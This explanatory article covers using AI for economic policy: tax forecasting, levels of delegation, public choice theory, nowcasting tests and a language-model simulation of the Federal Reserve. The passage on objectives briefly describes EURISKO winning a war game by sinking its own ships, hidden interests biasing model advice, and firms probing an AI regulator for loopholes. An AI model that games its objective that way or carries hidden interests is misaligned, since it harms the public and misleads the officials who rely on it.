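# Using AI for Economic Policy: What It Can Do and Whose Interests It Serves

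## What does it mean to use AI for economic policy?

Economic policy is the choices a state makes to try to influence output, employment, prices and the distribution of income. Computer models have informed those choices for decades, but the use of learned systems is newer. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error, not from rules written by hand. Officials now use these systems to measure and forecast the economy and to help draft policy, and a few governments have given such a system a formal role.

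### Fiscal and monetary policy

Fiscal policy is a government's decisions on taxes, spending and borrowing. Horton and El-Ganainy, in *Fiscal Policy*, an introduction published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explain its reach with an identity from national accounting:

GDP = C + I + G + NX

Output (GDP) is the sum of private consumption, private investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. The government controls its own purchases directly and influences the other terms through taxes, transfers and borrowing. A tax cut, for instance, leaves households with more to spend, so consumption tends to rise. Governments' goals vary, and may include ending a recession, paying for primary health care or preparing for an ageing population.

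Elected politicians decide on taxes and government spending. In the United States, Congress and the administration make these decisions and the central bank has no part in them, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the difference between monetary policy and fiscal policy*. In Britain, the finance minister, called the Chancellor of the Exchequer, proposes taxes and Parliament approves them.

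Monetary policy consists of a central bank's decisions on interest rates and the money supply, usually aimed at stable prices. The main tool is the policy rate, a short-term rate at which banks lend to one another. When it rises, other borrowing costs tend to rise too, so people and firms buy fewer houses, cars and machines, and inflation slows.

Many countries keep monetary policy out of politicians' hands, and *Monetary Policy* (Mathai, 2021) explains why. A government can promise low inflation and later expand the money supply anyway, because the surprise raises output for a while. After a few such surprises, the public expects inflation, and the country ends up with higher inflation. An independent central bank is better placed to keep the promise, and independence is associated with lower and steadier inflation. The independence is only partial, since the US Congress, for example, chose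 the Fed's goals of maximum employment and stable prices and gave it what the Federal Reserve's *Monetary policy* calls "operational independence" in pursuing them.

Using AI for economic policy is a form of delegation, which means handing part of a decision to another person, body or machine. Legislatures delegated economic decisions, partly to keep political interests out of them, long before anyone proposed delegating to AI.

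### A change in income tax, stage by stage

Britain's income tax is a convenient example because public bodies there document most of the steps. It is the government's largest source of revenue. In *Income tax*, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's independent fiscal forecaster, puts it at £329 billion for 2025-26, more than a quarter of all receipts. Suppose the Chancellor is considering adding a penny in the pound to the basic rate, which people pay on income between a tax-free allowance and roughly £50,000.

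The first task is to measure the economy. Employers deduct tax from wages and report the pay to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), so officials have fairly recent data on employees' earnings. But the self-employed file a return by the January after the tax year ends, so profits from April 2024 may not appear in the records until January 2026.

Forecasting starts from those records. The OBR gives HMRC a forecast of the whole economy, HMRC's analysts turn it into a forecast of receipts, and the two sides argue over the result, typically in two rounds of meetings. For employees the core of the model is short:

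growth in receipts ≈ (average tax rate × extra pay from new jobs) + (marginal tax rate × extra pay from higher earnings)

The two rates differ because someone who starts a job has a whole tax-free allowance to use, whereas a pay rise for someone already in work is taxed entirely in that person's top band. If the rates were 20% and 35%, for example, £10 billion of pay from new jobs would bring in £2 billion, and £10 billion of pay rises would bring in £3.5 billion. A forecaster who predicts total pay correctly can therefore still get the tax wrong by misjudging the split between new jobs and pay rises. Something similar happened to the OBR in its early years after 2010, when employment grew faster than it expected, earnings grew more slowly, and receipts fell short.

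The next step is to estimate the effects of each option. The UK government's *Direct effects of illustrative tax changes bulletin* (January 2025) estimated that adding one percentage point to the basic rate of income tax would raise £7.9 billion in 2026-27. The same increase would raise £2 billion on the higher rate and £235 million on the additional rate, which only the highest earners pay. To see who would pay, analysts use microsimulation, which applies each version of the tax rules to records of many individual households and adds up the results. *Policy impact assessment*, from CeMPA, a British research centre that specialises in microsimulation, uses this method to compare a package of reforms with a baseline. It leaves out any change in how much people work.

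Official costings allow for changes in behaviour where these look large. The OBR notes that a cut in fuel duty costs the Treasury slightly less than simple arithmetic suggests, because people drive more when fuel is cheaper. High earners can also move income from one year to another, and many did so around the cut in the top rate of tax in April 2013. Estimating these effects takes judgement, so the OBR checks the estimates, a process it describes in *You scrutinise policy costings, what does this entail*. The Treasury sends the OBR a note on each measure, and the two go back and forth until the OBR can endorse the estimate as "reasonable and central", though they sometimes fail to agree.

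None of these figures settles whether to raise the tax, because that depends on the government's goal. At the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government faced an OBR forecast that debt interest would average £14 billion a year more than forecast in the spring. It rejected "broad-based tax rises", according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and accepted a smaller margin against its own borrowing rule, £15 billion in 2029-30. A government with a different goal could have responded to the same forecast by adding the penny to the tax. In practice, the goal also matters earlier, when officials decide which options to cost. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, makes the general point that the stages of policy overlap, repeat and sometimes run in parallel.

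Officials advise and the Chancellor decides, according to the slides in HM Treasury's *HMT Budget and Autumn Statement*. *Evidence tax policy making* (2023), from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, concluded that the evidence officials gather is "not necessarily decisive". The House of Commons then considers the Budget in four steps, which the Hansard Society's *A procedural guide to the Budget process* lists as the financial statement, the debate, the Budget resolutions and the Finance Bill.

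Employers carry out most of the change through their payroll departments, which apply the new rate. The pay records employers send to HMRC provide the data for the next forecast.

### Three kinds of system

Forecasting models are used in the measuring and forecasting stages. In a traditional economic model, an economist writes the equations and then estimates the numbers in them. A machine learning model has much more freedom to find the relationships in the data. The main attraction of these models is that they can handle large, complex datasets and pick up patterns that older methods may miss (Bank of Canada, 2026). One common use is nowcasting, or estimating the present state of the economy before the official statistics arrive. Four European Central Bank economists disclosed in April 2026 that the bank had used a machine learning model, among other tools, to prepare interest rate decisions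 since the end of 2022 (Euronews, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, 2026). Related methods fill gaps in the data. For example, the Asian Development Bank has mapped poverty in the Philippines and Thailand from satellite images, which gives officials figures for the years between household surveys (Wirjo, Calizo and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Economic Policymaking*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, 2022).

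Planners trained by reinforcement learning are used to compare policy options. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward. A planner might, for example, set tax rates in a simulated economy whose workers respond to them. It receives a score, adjusts the rates and tries again, many times. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which Wirjo and colleagues cite as a tool for designing taxes. A planner can search through far more tax schedules than a Treasury team could assess. But someone must first express the goal as a number, so a choice that ministers often leave vague has to be made precisely before the planner can start.

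Language models are systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in words, and they can be used at any stage of policymaking. Central banks have actively adopted them, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI's models were the most popular among central banks in a BIS survey. A language model can turn news articles and company earnings calls into economic indicators, sort thousands of replies to a public consultation, or help draft a clause that changes a tax. It can also get simple facts wrong. In a case Medaglia describes, a model that the European Parliament offered the public for searching its archives misidentified the first President of the European Commission.

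Language models also differ from the other two kinds in that a single answer can combine forecasting, comparing options and choosing a goal, which the British process gives to separate people. If an official asks a model whether to raise the basic rate, the reply will rest on a view of the economy, a shortlist of options and an idea of what matters most, and the official may not see any of them.

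### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Four levels are enough for economic policy. They are similar to those in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, where the top level is "human-out-of-the-loop".

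| Degree | What people still do | In the income tax example |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies figures | Weigh the figures and choose | A model forecasts receipts with and without the extra penny |
| AI recommends | Accept, change or reject the proposal | A system proposes the extra penny and the Chancellor decides |
| AI decides unless overruled | Watch, and step in if they object | The new rate takes effect in April unless ministers block it |
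| AI decides alone | Monitor, and at most switch the system off | The system sets the rate each year and employers apply it |

The European Central Bank's model supplies figures. The United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania have gone further, at least formally, by giving AI systems official roles.

The authority formally given to an AI system is an imperfect guide to its influence. Under a borrowing rule with a £15 billion margin, a forecast that lowered expected receipts by £15 billion would almost force the Chancellor to act, even though the system behind it had only supplied a figure. Closing the gap would take about two pence on the basic rate of income tax. On the other hand, a person can have the formal power to approve a system's actions but little real control over them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by the user's role, from operator to observer,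 lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for systems that ask a person to sign off.

Delegation can also be hard to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe. Outside vendors and standardised tools reduce the government's control from the start. Once the system has replaced the staff who did the work, the government may no longer have the expertise to do without it.

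### Objectives and interests

An objective is the quantity that a system is built to make as large as possible. For a forecasting model it is usually some measure of accuracy. For a planner it is the reward, and if the planner is to serve a whole population, the reward has to be a social welfare function: a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number and so fixes how much each person counts. A common form is

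W = w₁u(y₁) + w₂u(y₂) + … + wₙu(yₙ)

where y is a person's income, u converts income into well-being, and w is the weight that the person receives.

The choice of formula can reverse the advice. For example, a government might have to choose between giving £1,000 to a household with an income of £20,000 a year and giving £3,000 to one with £80,000. If the formula treats well-being as income and weights both households equally, the payment to the richer household scores three times as high. If it treats well-being as depending on the proportional gain, as many economists do, the payment to the poorer household scores higher, because 5% is more than 3.75%. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different judgements about how to value each household's gain, which no amount of data can settle.

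A vested interest is a stake in the outcome of a policy, held by someone who influences it. A minister facing an election has one, and so does an adviser who owns property and is asked about the tax on rents. A hidden interest is a vested interest that shapes an AI system's output without the user being told, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, training might accidentally lead a model to advise against a tax that its maker would have to pay. Random forecasting errors don't count as hidden interests because they don't consistently favor anyone.

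Such interests can enter at four points. The objective can favour a group, because whoever writes the formula sets the weights. Training can bias the system, because the texts, records and human ratings it learns from represent some people better than others. The company that makes the system has its own stake in taxes and regulation, and its customers may have few alternatives. The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and central banks* (2025) lists reliance on a few providers among the risks. Finally, the body that runs the system, such as a ministry or central bank, chooses the data, instructions and questions, and can withhold answers it dislikes.

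## Why might AI serve the public better than officials do?

AI might serve the public better because officials can absorb little of the relevant information and have interests of their own. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that human policymakers face "overwhelming amounts of data" and pressure from vested interests, whereas AI can process data quickly and "avoid self-centered bias". The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026) asks whether AI should replace politicians altogether.

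Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Officials can take in only a small part of the data that bears on a decision.
2. Officials' interests differ from the public's, and the difference affects what they decide.
3. An AI system has neither limitation.
4. An AI system would therefore make better decisions for the public.

People on both sides largely accept the claim about data, though it holds better for some tasks than for others. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to do well at routine bank supervision, where data are ample, objectives are clear and the same decisions recur. They are much more worried about using it to protect the financial system as a whole, where the important events are rare. The BIS advised central banks to use AI to monitor data in real time but to leave setting interest rates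 to people, according to BusinessLIVE's *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (2024). But a perfectly informed official could still choose badly for the public, so much of the argument depends on the claim about interests.

### Why officials' interests may differ from the public's

Public choice theory assumes that voters, politicians and civil servants respond to incentives, as economists usually assume people do. Its founding text is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Tullock's definition, which Econlib quotes, assumes that all three groups are "mainly self-interested". Buchanan (2003) recalls in *Public Choice* that economists used to compare real markets with an ideal government that would correct every market failure. He and Tullock wanted to compare them with real governments instead.

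In Tullock's 1959 example, farmers vote on repairs to their local roads, and everyone shares the cost. Suppose there are 100 farmers, and each repair costs £1,000 but is worth only £600 to the farmer who uses the road. A majority of 51 farmers can still vote to repair their own roads. The bill is £51,000, or £510 each, so every member of the majority gains £90 and each of the other 49 farmers loses £510. The community is £20,400 worse off, although nobody has broken a rule or taken a bribe.

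In 1967 Tullock added the idea that Anne Krueger later named rent seeking. If a government can grant a monopoly or a tariff, firms will spend money competing for it. Only some can win, and the losers' spending produces nothing.

The economist George Stigler made the matching claim about regulators in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article. His leading case was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry. Stigler argued that the industry got the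 more expensive policy because existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm entering the business.

He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mostly on short journeys, so railways had more reason to want strict limits where their average haul was short. Across 48 states, the limits were stricter there, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. But they were also looser where the roads were good enough to bear heavy vehicles, which looks like ordinary concern for the public. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks.

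Later writers have mostly kept Stigler's question but given a weaker answer. An essay that ProMarket published for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Munger's *Self-Interest and Public Interest* (2011) discusses research showing that politicians and bureaucrats are often public-spirited, and argues that this doesn't refute public choice theory. Buchanan similarly conceded that people in political roles may act partly for the general interest, but held that ordinary incentives still matter to them. This weaker claim is enough for the argument about AI, provided that the incentives affect policy by a meaningful amount.

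### How far self-interest moves budgets and forecasts

Elections offer one way to measure that amount. In 1975 William Nordhaus proposed that voters judge a government on its recent record, so governments stimulate the economy before a vote. His theory holds only if voters are fooled repeatedly. Kenneth Rogoff later showed that a cycle can arise even if voters understand the incentive. Voters cannot directly see how competent a government is, so it spends visibly before the election to look competent. Economists call this pattern the political budget cycle.

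de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, looked for it in 104 countries between 1993 and 2022. Around elections, the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) rose by 0.6% of GDP. Pay for public employees was among the items that grew. Governments did not reverse the increase in the deficit afterwards, so deficits can ratchet up from one election to the next. The pattern was much the same in countries that were not democracies, whose rulers may also want a convincing win.

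The newest estimate for richer countries comes from Afonso, Alves and Silva Leal (2026), who used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*. They found that primary spending rose before regular elections, and that some of the increase in public investment began before the election year. They found no such pattern around early elections. This difference fits the theory, because a government can plan its spending around a date it knows years ahead.

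These estimates may still overstate the effect. Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation. De Haan and colleagues interpret the same meta-analysis as showing a statistically significant but economically small effect. On either interpretation, budget manipulation alone is a weak reason to replace elected governments.

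The evidence on official forecasts is stronger. A government that expects a surplus can put off raising taxes, so it has a reason to be optimistic. *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (NBER, 2011) summarises economist Jeffrey Frankel's comparison of official budget forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. Frankel and Schreger repeated the comparison with a closer look at Europe in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013).

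| Years ahead | Average over-optimism, 33 countries (% of GDP) | Average over-optimism, 17 European countries (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In the United States and Britain, budget forecasts made three years ahead were off by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the average deficit. Forecasters in both countries had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the deficit would end.

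Honest forecasters can also be too optimistic, so the size of officials' errors doesn't establish a motive. The eurozone provides better evidence because its rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) reports that between 1999 and 2007, governments there "assiduously and inaccurately" avoided forecasting deficits above that limit. Private forecasters, who studied the same economies but were not subject to the limit, did not show this bias.

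However, forecasters who don't answer to voters also make large, optimistic errors. *Worse Than You Think* (Estefania Flores, Furceri and colleagues, 2021) examined debt forecasts for 174 countries by the IMF and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm. After five years, debt exceeded the forecast by an average of about 10% of GDP. The errors were larger when debt was forecast to fall, perhaps because governments' savings plans achieved less than the forecasters had assumed. The IMF's *Global Public Debt Is Probably Worse Than it Looks* (2024) gives the same five-year figure. So does the Finance for Development Lab's *Decomposing forecast errors in LIC-DSAs, 2013-2024*, which covers low-income countries and finds that the optimism continued after reforms in 2017 meant to make forecasts more realistic. An AI forecaster with no stake in the result might therefore correct the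 bunching of forecasts just below a legal ceiling and still be too optimistic, especially if it assumed that governments' plans would succeed.

### Promises that a government gains by breaking

Officials can also serve the public badly without any selfish motive. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that this can happen through time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce today may no longer be the best one to carry out tomorrow. The standard example is a promise of low inflation.

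Suppose that 2% inflation is ideal. A government scores four points for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because the surprise raises output and employment. It loses the square of the gap between inflation and 2%:

score = 4 × (inflation − expected inflation) − (inflation − 2)²

| | Government delivers 2% | Government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 2% | 0 | +4 |
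| People expect 4% | −8 | −4 |

If people believe a promise of 2% inflation, the government gains four points by delivering 4% instead. If they expect 4%, firms and workers have already built that into prices and wages, so delivering 2% would cause a slump and score −8. Whatever people expect, 4% scores four points more than 2%. People can work this out, so they expect 4%, and the government ends up with −4. It would have scored 0 if it could have bound itself to the promise.

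The example holds even if the government is unselfish and the score perfectly measures the public's well-being. An AI system with no career or donors would also choose 4% if it were told to maximise that score afresh every year, so removing vested interests would not be enough. To do better, the system would have to be unable to reconsider, or have an objective that rewarded keeping the promise.

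### Rules and independent institutions

The simplest way to bind a government is a fixed rule. Milton Friedman wanted the Federal Reserve to increase the quantity of money by 3% a year regardless of circumstances. For years he assumed that officials would adopt the rule once economists persuaded them it was right. By 1984 he had concluded that the rule was against their interests (Friedman 1984, in *Monetary Policy Structures*). Under such a rule the Fed would be a "modest accounting agency", nobody would call its chairman the second most important person in the country, and "you might as well replace it with a computer". He thought that people easily persuade themselves that what is good for them is good for the country, and he did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

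The Fed has never adopted Friedman's approach, as Brookings' *Should monetary policy be run by a formula?* notes. Friedman's inflation forecast in the same talk is a reason for caution. He used the growth of the money supply to predict US inflation of something like 6 to 8% by the end of 1984, but it stayed close to 4%. He had tried to allow for new kinds of bank deposit, but the relationship between money and prices had changed, and a computer following a fixed rule could not have responded to that change.

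Budget rules have a mixed record. De Haan and colleagues found that strong fiscal rules partly reduced the effect of elections, as did IMF lending programmes. But Frankel found that official forecasts were even more biased in countries subject to the eurozone's deficit limits. Governments that exceeded the limits apparently adjusted their forecasts instead of their policies. Afonso and colleagues cite a 2025 study of EU countries, which reported that governments may cut taxes before an election if rules restrain their spending.

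Independent institutions deal with some of these evasions. Central banks are the familiar example. Fiscal councils, such as Britain's OBR, do a similar job for budgets by producing or checking the official forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in eurozone countries with an independent body to provide forecasts. Chile set up new budget institutions in 2000, and its official forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms. These comparisons suggest that ordinary institutions can remove a good part of the bias, though they can mislead because governments that are already disciplined may be more willing to create a watchdog. The EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025) reports that Europe's councils broadly judged their governments' growth and inflation forecasts plausible.

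An AI system should therefore often be compared with a central bank or fiscal council, rather than with a minister about to face an election. AI has two plausible advantages over these institutions. It could follow a much richer rule than Friedman's, using hundreds of indicators instead of only the money supply. It also has no reputation to protect. Friedman complained that when Congress required the Fed to announce monetary targets in 1975, the Fed evaded the requirement by switching between several definitions of money. A system with no interest in its own prestige would not have that motive, although the people running it might.

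The richer rule is harder to check. Anyone can see whether the money supply grew by 3%, but few people could tell whether a learned system had followed its objective. If the system also keeps learning, its future behaviour becomes harder to predict, which gives the public less reason to believe a promise made on its behalf and brings back some of the discretion that Friedman wanted to abolish.

### Who chooses the objective?

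Buchanan objected to comparing real markets with an ideal government, and the same objection applies to comparing real officials with an ideal AI. In simulations by Gasztowtt and colleagues, the AI policymaker has no self-centred bias because its payoff is usually the sum of everyone else's rewards. The researchers chose that payoff, but in a real country a person or body with its own interests would choose it.

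Even Friedman made this qualification. When an interviewer asked him late in life whether a computer should still run monetary policy, he said yes, but "it depends very much on how the computer is programmed" (quoted in Mankiw 2007, *Mac or PC?*). In the example of the farmers and their roads, a machine programmed to maximise the community's total gain would repair nothing, while one programmed to do what most voters want would repair the 51 roads and waste £20,400. The 51 farmers would vote for the second machine, though neither has ambitions of its own.

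An AI's objective can also produce bad results when nobody is trying to exploit it. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* imagines a Bank of England system that has "no values, only objectives". It cites EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to make the rest of its fleet faster, something a human admiral would not need to be told not to do. The column also describes something close to a new form of capture. A regulated firm could watch how the system responded in case after case, work out its objective and look for loopholes, without having to persuade it of anything. Random responses would make this harder, but a regulator has to be transparent and treat similar firms alike.

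Supporters reply, reasonably, that people can at least inspect and debate a written objective. In *Economist-less economics*, Atashbar accepts that bias in AI economists is unavoidable. He reports that GPT-3, an early language model, generated a flat denial that a wealth tax reduces inequality. He proposes labeling systems by their bias and letting voters choose which one the government uses.

However, a simple majority vote would give the 51 farmers their machine. Buchanan's own theory suggests a better procedure. *The Calculus of Consent* separates everyday politics from the choice of the rules that govern it, and asks for near-unanimity only on the rules. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had suggested requiring five-sixths of the votes. With that threshold, at least 84 farmers would have to join the scheme, and it would collapse because each would pay £840 for a repair worth £600. One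 group would find it much harder to capture an objective chosen under such a rule.

It might also be impossible to agree on a goal for the AI. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system tries out different taxes on a whole population and keeps revising them to reduce inequality. This works only if people broadly agree on the goal, and the paper concedes that such agreement is rare. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) likewise argues that disagreement among people makes it hard to program AI for decisions that involve moral trade-offs. Price stability probably comes closest to a shared goal, so delegating monetary policy to AI is easier to justify than delegating taxation.

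### Can a government bind itself to a machine?

In the inflation example, the government gains four points by breaking its promise. Suppose it hands the decision to an AI system that always delivers 2% inflation, but keeps the power to switch the system off. If switching it off would lose less than four points in trust and votes, the government will do so. People will foresee this and expect 4%, as they would without the AI system.

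In 1984, a member of Congress asked Friedman what would happen if Congress decided to override his rule. Friedman's preferred answer was a constitutional amendment. Supporters of AI can also point out that central bank independence seems to work even though legislatures can repeal it, presumably because repeal is slow and conspicuous. The law could protect an AI system in the same way, but it can protect a committee of people just as well. *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) adds that delegation helps if those who receive the power don't use it to seek rents in other ways, a condition that applies to both AI systems and committees.

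Making the system hard to switch off creates a different danger. According to the VoxEU column, a central bank whose AI had performed well for years would probably neglect its fallback arrangements, so stopping the AI in a crisis might endanger critical systems. One way to reduce this conflict would be to let ministers stop the system but have its powers pass to an independent committee. Ministers could then act on a malfunction without gaining control of interest rates before an election.

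### When political self-interest helps

Fear of losing office makes officials respond to voters, though supporters of using AI see it as a source of error. This fear does not always lead officials to spend more; Afonso and colleagues cite research in which voters tended to punish large deficits.

Friedman, who wanted to replace the Fed with an automatic rule, gives one of the best examples. In 1932, during the Great Depression, members of Congress were demanding that the Fed do more. It agreed to buy bonds on a large scale, which puts money into the banking system. George Harrison, the head of the New York Fed, left the meeting to start the purchases that afternoon, because he was testifying to Congress the next day and wanted to say they had begun. The Fed stopped buying less than two weeks after Congress adjourned. Friedman concluded that Congress, whose members face voters every two years,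 would make more small mistakes than an independent Fed but would avoid the disastrous ones.

An AI system has no office to lose, so electoral pressure can reach it only through people. Voters can still remove the ministers who chose the system and its objective, but this check is weaker if the objective is deliberately hard to change, as it must be to stop governments from breaking their promises. Rowley, in *Why fear AI when it can flag up biased, contradictory policies*, makes a more modest proposal that avoids this conflict. AI would expose policies that contradict one another, and elected politicians would still make every decision. Ministers would remain answerable to voters, but they could ignore the advice when it threatened their own interests, and Rowley accepts that reform would not be guaranteed.

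## How well can AI forecast the economy and the decisions made about it?

The argument for AI began with the claim that officials can take in only a small part of the data that bears on a decision. If taking in more data gives AI an advantage, it should forecast better, and anyone can later check its forecasts against what happened. On the evidence so far, AI is about as good as economists at estimating growth in the current quarter. It can also predict a central bank's decisions fairly well, but that is little evidence that it should make them.

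### How nowcasting works

Official GDP figures usually appear a month or more after the quarter ends, so a central bank that meets in the middle of a quarter has to set interest rates without knowing how fast the economy is growing. According to *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*, only 55% of countries publish quarterly GDP on time, and The Bahamas released its figures for 2024 at least eight months late. Nowcasting is meant to estimate current growth before the official figures are published.

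The forecaster starts by collecting data that come out sooner than GDP, such as electricity use, retail sales and business surveys. Some of these series are weekly and others monthly, and the method has to work even though several will be missing their latest values on any given day. A model then learns how the indicators relate to GDP from past quarters, for which both are available. It applies that relationship to the current quarter's incomplete data to estimate growth.

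The estimate changes as more data arrive. In many traditional models, each release has an effect of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (published figure − expected figure)

Suppose a model estimates growth at 0.4% and expects truck traffic to rise by 1%, but traffic rises by 3%. If the weight on traffic is 0.1, the 2-point surprise raises the growth estimate by 0.2 points, to 0.6%. Only the surprise changes the estimate, because the old estimate already allowed for the expected rise. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* uses this idea to show which new data moved an estimate and by how much. Its dynamic factor model condenses many series into a few common movements. The European Central Bank (ECB) counts such models among the most widely used for short-term forecasting.

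### The Czech National Bank's test

The Czech National Bank began adding machine learning models to its nowcasts in 2023. Its governor, Aleš Michl, reported the results in November 2026 in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank's economists, who combined all of its models with their own judgement, were compared with a single machine learning model running without human intervention. Both used the same data and forecast on the same day. The economists' forecasts of quarterly growth were off by an average of 0.21 percentage points, and the model's by 0.22.

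The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past quarters into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether electricity use rose by more than 1%. The tree's forecast is the average growth in the group the current quarter falls into. Chance patterns in the data can easily distort a single tree's forecast, so the bank uses 1,000 trees, builds each from a random part of the data and combines their forecasts.

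This test is fair in one important respect, because the bank has run it live since 2023 and nobody could adjust the model after seeing the outcome. But it covers at most about fifteen quarters, over which a 0.01-point gap in average error adds up to 0.15 points, so one bad quarter for either side could reverse the ranking. It also includes no shock on the scale of the pandemic. An average error of 0.22 points is large compared with normal growth. If the economy grew by 0.5%, a typical estimate would be about 0.3% or 0.7%.

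The economists used all the bank's models, so their forecast presumably drew on the random forest too. The result therefore mainly shows that the economists and the other models added very little to the random forest, rather than how people compare with machines.

Statistical models were matching the Czech central bank's forecasts long before the newer AI systems. The 2016 version of *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* found that a factor model was about as accurate as the bank's own nowcasts between 2005 and 2012, and that averaging the two was more accurate than using either alone. Gawthorpe (2021), in *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting*, reported that a random forest beat both the central bank and the finance ministry when forecasting one period ahead. The newer systems therefore look like a gradual improvement on older statistics, and the main gain may be that one model can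 now cheaply do what used to take a team. Michl said that "the judge remains human" for now, but he expects the machine to be better than the economists soon.

### What governments spend

The effects of fiscal policy are also hard to measure. Governments often spend more when the economy is weak, so a simple comparison would show high spending alongside low growth and make the spending look harmful. Economists try to avoid this error by recording when each decision was made and, where possible, why. Christina and David Romer did this for American tax changes by reading decades of speeches and congressional reports.

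Researchers can use AI to compile such records on a larger scale, and an IMF study has used it to map government spending actions in 64 countries. But a model could misread the evidence systematically. If it tended to classify road projects in election years as responses to a slump, for example, estimates of what the spending achieved would be wrong in every country with elections, and adding more countries would not correct the error.

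A government can also improve its own records. South Korea's dBrain+ system, which replaced an older one in 2022, handles the central government's budget, payments and accounts in one place. A model connected to such a system could track public spending almost as it happens. It would still have to estimate what people do with the money they receive, because a budget system doesn't record that.

### A simulated Federal Reserve

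Forecasters also try to predict what policymakers will do. The most detailed attempt with language models is *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), which simulates the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the group that sets American interest rates. A separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays each of the twelve voting members. Each copy receives a biography of its member, the economic data available at the time, and the committee's previous statement.

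Each simulated member first forms a private view of the right interest rate. The members then discuss the economy without naming a rate. Junior members speak first so that they don't just follow their seniors. In a second round, the members say which rate they want. Those who are less sure of their initial view change it more in response to arguments. The chair then proposes a rate, and the others support it or dissent. If more than half the committee supports the proposal, it passes. Otherwise, the result is the median of the members' preferred rates.

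The simulation covers 218 Fed meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Its average error is 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and it correctly classifies 91% of decisions as hikes, cuts or holds. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because the Fed held rates at 144 of the 218 meetings, so always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time.

| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Decisions classified correctly | Average error, 74 meetings where the Fed moved (basis points) |
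|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

The simulation easily beats the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. It also beats the no-change forecast by a wide margin at meetings where the Fed changed rates. At the other 144 meetings, the no-change forecast is perfect by definition, while the figures imply that the simulation was off by about 6 basis points on average. The paper's main comparison leaves out the futures market, which would be a harder test. Traders there bet on the Fed's next decision, often after officials have hinted at it.

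The second row of the table shows that the accuracy comes from the initial opinions rather than the discussion. It uses the same opinions but replaces the discussion with a voting formula, and its forecasts are slightly better overall. In an earlier version of the paper, the language models' discussion reduced the average error by 29% compared with the formula, according to comments by an ECB economist in March (Holm-Hadulla, 2026, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*). By July this advantage had disappeared, and Kazinnik and Sinclair concluded that discussion mainly helps members agree. Without it, the number of dissents rises by about 40%.

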